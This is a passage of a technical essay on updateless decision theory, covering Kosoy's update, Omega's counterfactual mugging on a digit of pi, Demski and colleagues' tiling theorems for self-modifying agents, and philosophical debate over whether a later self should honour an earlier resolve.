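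Under Kosoy's update, an agent that observes h attaches two numbers to each environment e: the probability that e gave to h, and the expected utility that e provides if h doesn't happen, weighted by the probability of that. The later self then scores each option as

score = minₑ [Pₑ(h) × Eₑ(U | h) + Pₑ(not h) × Eₑ(U | not h)]

where U is utility. If the urn holds n black balls, the chance of "not yellow" is (30 + n)/90, and the yellow balls contribute (60 − n)/10 dollars. Betting on black scores n/10 + (60 − n)/10 = $6 for every n. Betting on red scores 3 + (60 − n)/10, which falls to $3 if all 60 balls are black.

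| Bet if the ball isn't yellow | Before the draw | After ordinary updating | After Kosoy's update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $6 | $0 | $6 |
| Red | $3 | $3 | $3 |

The two selves agree because the terms in the brackets add up to the expected utility that the earlier self used. To update this way, the agent only has to know what it does in the cases where h doesn't happen, not its whole policy.

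The same bookkeeping makes an agent pay Omega. Suppose the set contains one environment where Omega has predicted that the agent will pay and another where it has predicted a refusal. For such problems, infra-Bayesians give the agent infinite utility if it proves a prediction wrong, so the worst environment is never one where Omega is mistaken. The agent knows that the coin landed heads but still counts what it would have received after tails, so paying scores 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45 and refusing scores $0.

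Keeping a summary also saves work. With 20 yes-or-no observations, an earlier self that records only how each later situation affects its own expected utility needs about a million numbers for each available action, instead of about a trillion for a full record. The earlier self can also estimate these effects from experience. For example, it may have learned that keeping secrets tends to help, even when revealing one looks like a good idea, without knowing exactly in which situations the benefits occur.

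An agent could use this update on a digit of pi if it had recorded a probability of 1/2 for each parity before it calculated. But the two selves agree only if they consider the same environments. While calculating, the later self may discover that it was wrong about how its actions affect other branches, perhaps because it misunderstood how Omega makes predictions. The numbers it carried forward are then based on a mistake, and the theorem does not determine whether it should correct them.

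### Fair problems and whole policies

A design *tiles* if an agent that has it doesn't want to change it in its later selves. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski describes the search for such designs as mainly a search for the conditions for trust, since an agent that trusts its later selves has no motive to alter them. He hopes the results will eventually help explain when an AI system would preserve its own safety properties and when people could justifiably trust it.

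Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied tiling in 2013 for agents that act only on proofs. Such an agent would like to prove that anything its successor proves safe is safe. But Löb's theorem, which also causes the trouble at the Troll Bridge, prevents the agent from proving this in general for a successor that uses the same axioms. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that year that this obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. Demski and colleagues build on his remark to prove tiling theorems for updateless agents, although they call their results mathematical sketches.

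Demski and colleagues model a self-modification as an action that forces the agent to respond to certain observations in a fixed way. In their model, every such action has a twin that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent unmodified. If a robot can rewire its circuits with a soldering iron, the twin is pretending to solder. Any policy that includes self-modifications can then be translated into one that doesn't, by replacing each modification with its twin and writing the forced responses into the policy. They call the result the effective policy. They assume that the translation always ends in a single policy, which excludes endless loops of modifications, and that every modification is certain to work.

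The fairness assumption requires any two policies with the same effective policy to have the same expected utility. An environment can fairly punish agents for walking east, because they can walk in another direction, but not for being written in C++ rather than Python. A tiling theorem needs some assumption like this, because otherwise an environment could punish every agent that keeps its design.

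Under this assumption, UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers to modify itself. This is because a self-modifying policy and its translation have the same effective policy, and so the same expected utility. For every policy that modifies the agent, another does equally well without modifying it.

Suppose that before Omega's coin toss an agent can rewire itself to pay on heads. Rewiring is worth $45, and so is pretending to rewire and then paying on heads. UDT 1.1 can choose the second policy and follow it. An updateful agent can't, so it strictly prefers to rewire itself beforehand. The theorem doesn't rule out indifference, so an updateless agent might still rewire itself because it has no reason not to.

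Some mathematical muggings aren't fair in this sense. For example, Omega rewarded inductor A but not inductor B only because its surgery missed A's methods of calculating pi. If B could adopt A's methods, it would have a reason to, and the theorem wouldn't apply.

Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying even for fair problems, because a single calculation determines every choice and no self has to trust another. Running the calculation again at each decision wouldn't change this, because each self would still work out the whole policy. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had proposed a stricter standard, the Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Under this principle, a tiling result should allow for a later self whose choices the earlier self can't predict, so the earlier self has to base its trust on more abstract reasoning about how the later self decides. An agent that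 is learning mathematics needs this kind of trust because, as Garrabrant argued, its later selves will know theorems it has never considered.

### Trusting a choice before knowing it

UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time and can be uncertain about the rest of its policy, so it looks better suited to the Vingean principle. But it has the coordination problem from the button game, where an agent that expects to press red would gain by modifying itself to press green in both rounds.

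Demski and colleagues first exclude such cases by assuming that if some policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of its actions, judged separately, also looks at least as good. The button game breaks this condition because green in both rounds is the best policy, but green in one round looks worse than red to an agent that expects red in the other. Under this condition and fairness, UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modification, because the matching action in the effective policy must look at least as good. But the proof assumes that the agent is in no trap of its own making, which Demski and colleagues call "a bold and unjustifiable assumption", so it gives the agent no reason to trust its own decision procedure.

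Their main theorem replaces this with five assumptions about an agent that chooses now and will choose again after a different observation. The table uses "now" and "later" only for convenience, since the theorem does not involve time.

| Assumption | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | Each modification fixes the response to exactly one other observation, and that response can't be another modification. |
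| Fine-grained fairness | Forcing a later action is worth the same as pretending to force it, supposing that the agent would take that action anyway. |
| Faith in joint argmax | The agent values "my later self will do its part in the best pair of actions" at least as highly as the best pair it can name. |
| Action coordination | The agent is certain that the later action that looks best on its own also belongs to the best pair. |
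| Knowledge of the decision procedure | The agent is certain that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, although it needn't know what action that will produce. |

("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest value.) The proof goes through a chain of comparisons:

value of forcing a later action
= value of pretending to force it, if the later self would take it anyway
≤ value of the best pair of actions
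≤ value of the best action now, if the later self does its part in the best pair
= value of the best action now, if the later self simply follows UDT 1.0

The first step uses fine-grained fairness. The second holds because no pair is better than the best one, and the third uses faith in joint argmax. In the last step, action coordination and knowledge of the decision procedure let the agent replace "does its part in the best pair" with "follows UDT 1.0". Forcing the later action is therefore never strictly better than leaving the later self free.

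The third step is the most demanding. Suppose the later self must open one of two boxes and, under the agent's prior, the left box is worth $6 and the right box $4. The agent hasn't compared these numbers yet and assigns probability 3/4 to its later self choosing the left box. It values leaving the choice open at 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = $5.50. Forcing "left" is worth $6, so the agent would pay up to 50 cents to bind its later self. Faith in joint argmax rules this out by requiring the agent to value the later choice at $6 or more before it knows what the choice will be.

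Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent doesn't have to predict the later action, but it must estimate the action's value as well as if it could predict it. They consider this almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

Action coordination is also restrictive. In the button game, any agent that would press red violates it, because green belongs to the best pair. An earlier version of the theorem required an even stronger condition, that learning one of the agent's actions never changes which action is best elsewhere.

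In the proof, the agent also calculates expectations about its own expectations. Paul Christiano and others worked out in 2013 how a probability distribution can describe itself without contradiction, but no real computer could run their system.

Demski and colleagues think later work could considerably relax the limit of one forced response. They expect some limit to remain for agents that learn, because an agent can't learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good. At any finite time, it will have seen only some of the consequences.

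### What a calculating agent observes

These theorems assume that the agent has a usable prior and can list its possible observations. An agent that is learning mathematics has neither.

A logical inductor's early prices are too unreliable to serve as the prior in the theorems, which also assume that every self uses the same prior. Policy selection doesn't meet that assumption, because its early budget grows and later policies come from later belief states.

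No short list of statements sums up what an agent learns by thinking, so Demski and colleagues treat its entire belief state as the observation. A policy then assigns an action to each possible belief state.

An agent using UDT 1.0 then has to consider sentences such as "in belief state Q, I pay", and weigh the consequences by how likely each belief state is. But a sentence that describes a whole future belief state is too long for a logical inductor to have assigned it a probability.

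Sam Eisenstat's Bayesian logical induction is an attempt to supply the missing probabilities. It starts with an ordinary logical inductor whose prices already obey the basic rules of probability. For example, the prices of a claim and its negation add up to $1. It then changes only the prices of sentences too long for any trader to have bought or sold yet, so the market remains a logical inductor.

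The new prices must satisfy two main conditions. If the agent supposes that a later market will have a certain list of prices, its probability for a claim, on that supposition, must be the claim's price on the list. If it supposes several lists from different days, the latest one counts. And today's price for any claim φ must be the average of its possible prices tomorrow:

P_today(φ) = Σ_Q P_today(tomorrow's list is Q) × Q(φ)

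Here Q(φ) is the price of φ on list Q. Eisenstat rounds the prices so that the sum is over finitely many lists.

Suppose a bet on "the digit is even" costs 50 cents today, and the agent thinks tomorrow's price is equally likely to be 30 or 70 cents, which average to 50 as required. If the price turns out to be 70 cents, the agent's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.7. This is now an ordinary update on the observation "tomorrow's list is Q", like the update on a truthful report about a die. The agent has the definite observation and the probability for it that UDT needs.

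The conditions also have a useless solution, in which the agent is certain that tomorrow's prices will be the same as today's. Its average of tomorrow's possible prices then automatically equals today's price, but it gives probability zero to any change that actually happens. The agent would also see no point in thinking. In the $10 parity bet, waiting for a price of 30 or 70 cents is worth $4, but an agent that is sure the price will stay at 50 cents expects to gain nothing by waiting.

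The inductor's prices for shorter sentences would probably contradict this certainty, because an inductor learns that its prices change. Eisenstat's conditions don't prevent the contradiction, and Demski and colleagues conclude that his proposal is incomplete. They also suggest a version without rounding, in which the agent estimates the probability that tomorrow's prices will fall within a small distance of each possible list.

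### Further requirements on beliefs

Even with a probability for every belief state, an agent needs sensible beliefs about what would happen if it acted a certain way in one of those states. In a 2023 report, *Logically updateless decision-making*, Soto and Demski set out additional requirements that let them define a version of UDT for a logical inductor. According to Demski and colleagues, this version isn't very good, and the work didn't produce a tiling theorem.

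The report also considers when an updateless agent should let its later actions depend on what it learns, a question that came up between Soto and Yudkowsky in the comments on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. Once belief states count as observations, "follow my later prices" is one of many possible policies. Whether the agent chooses it depends on what its early beliefs imply about acting on those prices, so it needs a way to generalize from the little it knows to a huge number of belief states it has never considered.

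Soto proposed a requirement called universal instantiation for this purpose. An agent must believe each particular case of a general claim at least as strongly as the claim itself, even if the case is too long to have a market price. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that Omega rewards every agent that would pay, whatever that agent's belief state. It must then be at least 90 per cent sure that this holds for an agent in any particular belief state, even one that takes a million pages to describe.

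Another requirement is that expected values add up. If the agent expects $45 from Omega and $4 from a bet, it should expect $49 from the two together. Ordinary probability theory guarantees this, but an inductor's beliefs about very long sentences may violate it. Demski and colleagues conjecture, but haven't proved, that some version of these requirements, combined with Eisenstat's, would let UDT 1.0 work for an agent that learns mathematics and would yield a more realistic tiling theorem.

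### Weakening the assumptions

Demski published a second tiling paper, *Communication & Trust*, in 2025. In *Understanding Trust Project Update*, he calls it an incremental improvement on the first. The first paper treats self-modifications as a separate class of actions whose effects are known and certain to occur. In the second, the agent assigns every action some probability of disrupting its later computation. A robot might therefore have to consider whether carrying a magnet past its memory will change how it makes decisions, even if it doesn't intend to modify itself.

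This makes self-modification more realistic, but an agent may still misjudge a choice it hasn't made yet. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned and undated manuscript with no sign of peer review, weakens that assumption by allowing the agent to undervalue its later self's choice by up to some amount ε. Since the other steps of the proof don't magnify the error, a self-modification can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. In the example of the two boxes, ε is 50 cents.

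The manuscript then claims that this error shrinks to zero on average for an agent that learns from repeated decisions. The agent tests hypotheses that recommend actions and predict rewards, and it stops relying on those whose predictions prove too high. The average error can approach zero even if the agent never stops making mistakes. For example, if the agent makes a $10 error in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, its average error is $1 after 100 rounds and 10 cents after 10,000.

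Even if the proof is correct, a good average is of limited use when a single early modification can be permanent. An agent that modifies itself in round 4 may no longer exist in its original form to benefit from the lower error in round 10,000.

The basic version also assumes that the agent's action after one observation carries no information about its action after another. The manuscript gives an example of how the agent can choose badly when this assumption fails. One action yields 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does elsewhere, and a second yields 0.8 or 0.1. The first is better by 0.1 in either case. But if the agent expects the worse case if it takes the first action and the better case if it takes the second, it values them at 0.2 and 0.8 and picks the second.

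Newcomb's problem has the same structure, because taking both boxes always adds $1,000, but the opaque box tends to be empty when the agent does so. An assumption that excludes such connections therefore excludes many of the problems that updateless decision theory was designed to solve. The manuscript offers two ways to drop this assumption: accept that the agent may miss the best policy, or require the agent to keep exploring.

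Demski has also proposed studying when one agent that updates its beliefs should trust another. In MATS's *Abram Demski*, a project description for a research-training programme, one logical inductor represents human scientific and philosophical progress and another represents progress in AI. Because both update, neither has to act on its poor first beliefs.

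## Whether the later self has a reason to comply

Suppose an agent hears in the morning that Omega will visit in the evening. It doesn't know whether the digit is odd or even, values the policy of paying at $45, and decides to pay if asked. It does nothing to enforce the decision. By evening it has calculated that the digit is even, and Omega asks for $10. The agent is free to refuse, and it no longer expects anything in return for paying. Most people on both sides of the debate accept that the morning self should have bound the evening self if it could have done so easily. They disagree about whether an unbound evening self has any reason to pay.

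### The price of a lock

An agent that pays only when forced must first buy a device to force it. If the device costs $20, buying it is worth $25 in the morning, whereas an agent that simply carries out its decision gets the full $45. McClennen, in *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, makes this complaint about the rules of shared institutions. He calls precommitment and threats second best because they use up scarce resources and bring people's choices only partly into line with the rules. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, suggests that paying to precommit may be needlessly roundabout if rational agents can resolve on a course and then follow it.

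Resolute choice, which McClennen defended in a 1990 book, would save the cost of the device. But he has to explain why a later self would keep a resolve it no longer likes. According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, he answers that the later self has an incentive to keep it when resolute choice gives the best result for the person's selves taken together.

The answer works well for temptation. Someone wants to watch one episode of a series but knows they will then want a second. They would rather watch none than two, so they leave the television off if they can't trust themselves to stop after one. The later self also prefers one episode to none, so it benefits from being able to stop.

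This argument works less well for Omega. If the morning self had bought the device, the evening self would have lost $30 instead of $10, so the evening self has some reason to be glad that the morning self trusted it. But the morning self didn't buy the device, and the evening self is now choosing between losing $10 and losing nothing.

David Gauthier, the other main defender of resolute choice, proposed a test in the 1990s that separates these cases. Roughly, an agent should continue with a plan if it still expects to do better by continuing than it would have done without the plan. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the predictor puts $1 million in the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the small one. An agent that planned to leave the $1,000 and now sees the million passes the test, because without the plan it would have had only $1,000.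 The agent that owes Omega $10 fails, because it would have lost nothing without the plan. So this defence covers what Demski calls all-upside problems but not the gambles.

Even the narrower claim has critics. Gauthier's theory relies on the idea that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. *Practical Rationality and Preference*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of essays on Gauthier's work, reports Derek Parfit's objection that acting on a rational disposition isn't always rational. The stock-market agent shows why one might agree with Parfit. A disposition to refuse the researcher's demand is valuable because it normally keeps the virus from being deployed. But if the researcher mistakenly deploys it anyway, the agent loses more by refusing than by paying, so one could think the agent should pay even though the disposition is a good one to have.

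### A different agent at each moment

The most systematic case against complying rests on the claim that the two selves do not form a single decision-maker. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that, for purposes of rationality, your relation to your past self is not importantly different from your relation to someone else. On his view, what you ought to believe depends on your present state of mind, and your past beliefs matter only through the traces they have left in it.

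Hedden begins with an apparent counterexample, a physicist called Fickle Frank who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics several times a day without new evidence. Frank seems irrational, but the physicists at a conference in Frankfurt, who disagree with one another just as much, do not. Hedden attributes this to the physicists having different evidence from one another, whereas Frank has the same evidence all day. On this account, if the physicists all had the same evidence, they ought to agree too.

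Hedden supports the view with puzzles about personal identity. In one, a machine scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and creates exact duplicates in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers dispute whether either duplicate is the original woman. Hedden thinks we can work out what each duplicate should believe from her evidence without settling that dispute. A rule that ties your beliefs to those of your past self would require us to settle it first. Schwarz, who thinks people should keep some beliefs after losing the evidence for them, would reject this conclusion.

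Anthony DiGiovanni applies Hedden's view to updateless choice. He treats "you at time 0" and "you at time 1" as two agents who mostly share values but have different evidence. Each should choose what is best given its own values and evidence, and their choices may together produce a loss that both would have liked to avoid. DiGiovanni denies that this makes the later agent irrational, because it did not choose the whole sequence.

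DiGiovanni applies this view even to Parfit's hitchhiker, in which a driver finds you dying in the desert and will take you to the city only if he predicts that you will pay him there. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith observed that in the desert he would gladly arrange for a bomb to blow off his arm if he didn't pay, and he wondered why he shouldn't skip the bomb and just pay. DiGiovanni answers with a case in which your mother, who cares about your survival as much as you do, meets you and the driver in the city. The driver, who is too frail to harm anyone, demands that she burn $5. She has no reason to burn it because you are already safe, and DiGiovanni holds that you have no reason to pay the driver for the same reason.

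### Shared values, intentions and policies

One objection is that the two selves want the same thing. In the transparent-box case, both want the agent to receive $1 million, so it seems the later self should leave the $1,000. DiGiovanni agrees that they share this goal but says that the later self can see what is in the large box and can't make the million any more likely to be there. If the earlier self wanted a different choice, it should have bound the later self, and the fault lies in its inability to do so.

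Merely intending that a later self will pay doesn't make it pay or oblige it to. DiGiovanni compares this to endorsing a social norm, which doesn't oblige other people to follow it. He accepts that if the earlier self can psychologically fix what the later self does by deciding in advance, it should do so, but he points out that justifying this doesn't require updateless decision theory.

This seems to prove too much, since some time always passes between deciding to do something and doing it. DiGiovanni replies that normally either nothing relevant changes in that time, or the decision has already set the action in motion and leaves nothing to choose. Omega's visit differs because the agent has learned something important and still has a choice. He also thinks other motives help people stick to everyday decisions. Someone who has driven to the gym may find it easier to exercise than to go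 home, and someone who promised to keep a secret may feel guilty about telling it. He can't imagine feeling worse about taking the $1,000 once he sees both boxes, even if he had psyched himself up to leave it.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* is more optimistic. It recommends making one general commitment to do whatever one would have wanted to precommit to doing, and then treating later compliance as loyalty to one's past self. For example, telling yourself at night to get up early can make you do it, even if you don't feel like it in the morning. The post accepts that it is an empirical question whether anyone could keep such a commitment with their life at stake. Psychologists could study how often a resolve survives new information, and a programmer could inspect an artificial agent's code.

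Whether the morning self's resolve would hold matters because Omega rewards agents that would actually pay. If the resolve would survive the calculation only 20 per cent of the time, and Omega gives the reward with the same probability, the resolve is worth 0.2 × $45 = $9. DiGiovanni worries that people overestimate what their intentions achieve. An agent may pay $10 out of loyalty to a resolve that never controlled its behaviour and so gave Omega no reason to expect payment.

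A defender of updateless choice can instead say that the agent is choosing a policy, and that paying is the policy that makes the most money. DiGiovanni answers that it does so only on average, under a prior that leaves the digit uncertain. The evening self is no longer uncertain about the digit, so judging its choice by that prior assumes that it should choose updatelessly, which is what the defender set out to show.

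Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, considers the complaint that an agent should act on its current probabilities instead of its initial ones. This complaint also assumes its conclusion if "should" means "maximises expected utility by current probabilities". Meacham thinks we should choose between the rules by asking which gives better verdicts across cases, and no calculation about Omega's game can replace that judgement. Both sides agree that the policy is worth $45 by one set of probabilities and −$10 by the other, but they disagree about which set defines success.

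Some defenders try to break the tie by pointing out that anyone who thinks about the problem today is in the morning self's position. They argue that we study decision theory to guide later choices, so we should favour the theory that does best on average over what may happen. Before Omega arrives, that is a good reason to adopt a policy of paying. But the argument doesn't apply to an agent that first hears of the game after calculating the digit, and a critic can still ask why the average should include cases that the agent has ruled out.

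### Blaming the missing lock

DiGiovanni's advice to blame the earlier self's inability to bind the later one resembles the Binding Principle, which Meacham takes from a 2004 paper by the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Under this principle, a bad result doesn't count against a decision theory if it happens only to agents that can't bind themselves.

In the Satan's Apple example, Eve gets no new information. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) and offers them to her one by one within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Taking any one piece makes no difference to whether she takes infinitely many, so she always does better by taking it. She therefore takes them all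 and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would get nearly the whole apple and stay in Eden.

Meacham rejects the principle because an agent that can bind itself faces a different problem, with more options. If Eve would be fine with a lock, that only shows she would be fine in that different problem. We could excuse a theory for the bad result if no rule could avoid it without binding, but some rules do.

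Meacham constructs one such rule, which he calls cohesive decision theory. In its simplest form, it resembles UDT 1.1 in that the agent follows the complete strategy that looks best by its initial probabilities and utilities. The agent needs no willpower, foresight or earlier promise, because the rule applies directly to the choice it faces.

A rule that relies on a later self's compliance, such as cohesive decision theory, can give bad advice when that compliance is unlikely. Meacham describes an alcoholic who would enjoy an evening at a bar without drinking, but who expects to drink if she goes. Cohesive decision theory tells her to go, because the best strategy is to go and stay sober.

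### Judging the procedure instead of the moment

Demski defends updateless choice by asking what a decision problem is. Many philosophers describe one by listing what an agent believes, what it wants and what it can do at a given moment. On that description, the evening self faces a simple choice between −$10 and $0. Some philosophers conclude that updateful theories are about which act is best and updateless theories are about which policy is best, so the two don't conflict.

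Demski thinks this leaves out how the agent got into the situation. His example is the Smoking Lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke, while smoking is harmless. Causal decision theory recommends smoking to anyone who enjoys it. An agent that follows this advice, and knows that it does, will smoke whether or not it has the lesion. The statistics that link smoking to cancer therefore can't apply to agents like it. A description of the agent's beliefs at one moment may look consistent even though no such agent could face the problem as described.

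Demski therefore defines a decision problem as a process that takes in a whole decision procedure and returns an outcome and its utility. The result may depend on what the procedure would do in several situations, including ones that never occur. Omega's coin game is such a process, and a procedure that pays Omega earns $45 on average. Demski also argues that an agent is by its nature a collection of parts and decisions that serve common purposes, as a shark's skin serves its swimming, so good advice shouldn't set the parts against one another.

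For a digit of pi, the definition doesn't specify whether the process draws a new position each time, which favours paying, or always uses the same even digit, which favours refusing. The morning self's ignorance doesn't determine which process it faces. Demski recognises a related difficulty for his view. A decision problem, as he defines it, doesn't include a prior, so an updateless agent has to supply its own, and he sees choosing which mathematical truths to include in it as a main philosophical problem for the theory.

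Demski also allows that an agent could refuse to pay. It might care about how the coin really landed, and want money only in the world that turns out to be actual. Its earlier and later selves could then share the goal of serving whichever world is real, even though the later one refuses to pay. Demski hasn't fully worked out this idea, but it suggests that a theory can forbid conflict between selves without requiring every agent to pay.

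### An earlier self that never existed

The evening self in this example had a real earlier self who knew about the game, didn't know the digit and decided to pay. Omega can ask for money even if none of this happened.

| Agent's history before Omega asks | What paying would honour |
|---|---|
| It knew about the game but not the digit | A decision that its earlier self made |
| It knew about neither | A decision that its earlier self would have made |
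| It has known the digit for as long as it has existed | A decision by a self that it never was |

Nesov's original story gives the agent no chance to commit in advance, so it belongs in the second row at best. An AI whose designers stored the digits of pi in its memory belongs in the third. UDT1.01 uses only belief states that the agent really had, and this AI never had one in which it didn't know the digit. If the designers didn't know the digit, their ignorance might take the place of an earlier self's, but then the AI would be deferring to other people.

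DiGiovanni thinks these cases show where the practical argument for updatelessness stops applying. He accepts that an earlier self may benefit from convincing its successor to be updateless. But he notes that no earlier version of him "floated around in a void" before it knew whether it would exist. If no earlier self was ever ignorant of the fact in question, none could have gained from the later self deferring to it.

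Defenders can reply that a policy has a value whether or not anyone adopted it. Meacham's rule works this way. He finds it arbitrary to use the probabilities an agent happened to start with, and prefers "ur-priors", the probabilities the agent ought to have if it had no evidence. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* similarly works out afresh, for each situation, what one should have committed to. It argues that this is necessary when the coin is deterministic. Theories that evaluate only the rules or dispositions an agent has actually formed may fail if the agent didn't anticipate the game, since the other outcome was never possible.

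The reply is strong for an ordinary fair coin, because an agent without evidence should give heads a probability of 1/2, whether or not the agent was ever in that state. But even without evidence, the agent is certain that the digit of pi is even, because Meacham represents beliefs with ordinary probability functions, which assume logical omniscience. Under cohesive decision theory, paying is then worth −$10, so the agent should refuse.

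To restore the 1/2, a defender has to remove some of the agent's mathematical knowledge too, and then has to decide how early is early enough, as in policy selection. Meacham has a version of his rule that averages over the possible initial probabilities when the agent is unsure of them. If 0.5 and 0.95 are equally likely to have been the initial probability of "even", paying is worth 0.5 × 45 − 0.5 × 4.50 = $20.25. But this assumes there is a fact about what the initial probability was. If the earlier self is hypothetical, someone has to choose how much weight to give each candidate.

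A policy can be evaluated even if nobody adopted it, but the evaluation requires a probability. A real earlier self supplies one. Without a real earlier self, the defender has to pick a possible one. In the symmetric game, this matters little because every candidate would favour paying. In the one-sided game, the candidates disagree, so the answer depends on which one the defender picks.

The mathematical case also raises a question for Hedden about what counts as evidence. His physicists may disagree because their evidence differs, but a calculation tells the agent nothing new about the outside world. If only information about the outside world counts, the morning and evening selves should have had the same belief about the digit all along, and the morning self's 1/2 was a mistake. If the memory of a calculation also counts, as part of the agent's present state of mind, each self may have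 been right at the time. Neither view gives the evening self a reason to act on the 1/2.

### Theories that would replace themselves

In 1982, Brian Skyrms pointed out that choosing a decision theory is itself a decision, so a theory can be applied to the choice of whether to use it. A theory is self-recommending if it ranks its own use among the best options. Meacham shows that both standard theories can fail this test. Followers of evidential decision theory take both transparent boxes, so they tend to get $1,000. Before the prediction, a rule of leaving the small box is much better by the theory's own standard. Causal decision theory fails the test in the case of Satan's apple.

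An agent that expects to forget how a coin landed, or to start valuing only money, may fail the test harmlessly, because it can want a different rule for its later self without finding fault with its present rule. Meacham therefore considers only agents that expect to keep the same values, follow their chosen rule and update by the standard formula. The last condition holds when an agent learns from observation but not when it learns by calculating, so the test must be extended to cover a mathematical coin.

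Whether an updateful theory recommends its own use can change over time. In the morning, it assigns a value of $0 to its own use in Omega's game and $45 to a rule of paying, so it recommends replacing itself. In the evening, it still assigns $0 to its own use but −$10 to the rule of paying, so it recommends keeping itself. Someone who treats the morning result as a defect has already given the morning self's probabilities a special role.

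Replacing a decision theory also achieves less than deference would. A comment on *Can you control the past* notes that when an agent uses causal decision theory to choose its replacement, the new theory still ignores correlations that existed before the change. If a predictor examined the agent last year and the agent rewrites itself today, it will still take both boxes when it meets that predictor. Both sides can agree that this limits what an agent can gain by changing theories.

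Pettigrew (2023) argues in *On choosing how to choose* that a theory which recommends against its own use can't be correct. If the theory were correct, using it would be irrational. But it can't be irrational for an ideal agent to use the correct account of rationality, so the theory contradicts itself. Passing this test does little to show that a theory is correct, since a theory that permits everything also permits its own use.

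Pettigrew prefers this test to the usual arguments from sequences of bad choices, partly because some philosophers assign the choices in a sequence to different selves. His test involves a single choice of theory. It also evaluates a theory by its performance across the problems the agent may face, so a loss in one unusual case doesn't necessarily rule it out. Expected utility theory passes the test, unlike many of its rivals.

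However, the version he tests assumes that the agent's options don't affect the state of the world. Omega breaks this assumption, because what it does depends on the agent's procedure. Its game also casts doubt on the premise that using a correct theory can't be irrational. If a predictor pays agents to use a different theory, it may be rational to switch even though the original theory was right about every individual act. This is Parfit's point about dispositions, applied to theories. DiGiovanni likewise says that the agent that does best by the time-slice standard need not believe in it.

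Someone who accepts Pettigrew's premise and someone who accepts Parfit's point could agree on every probability and payoff in the game. Both would advise the morning self to adopt a theory that requires paying, if adopting it would control the evening self. They would still disagree about whether an evening self that escaped that control and kept its $10 had acted irrationally or done what it should.
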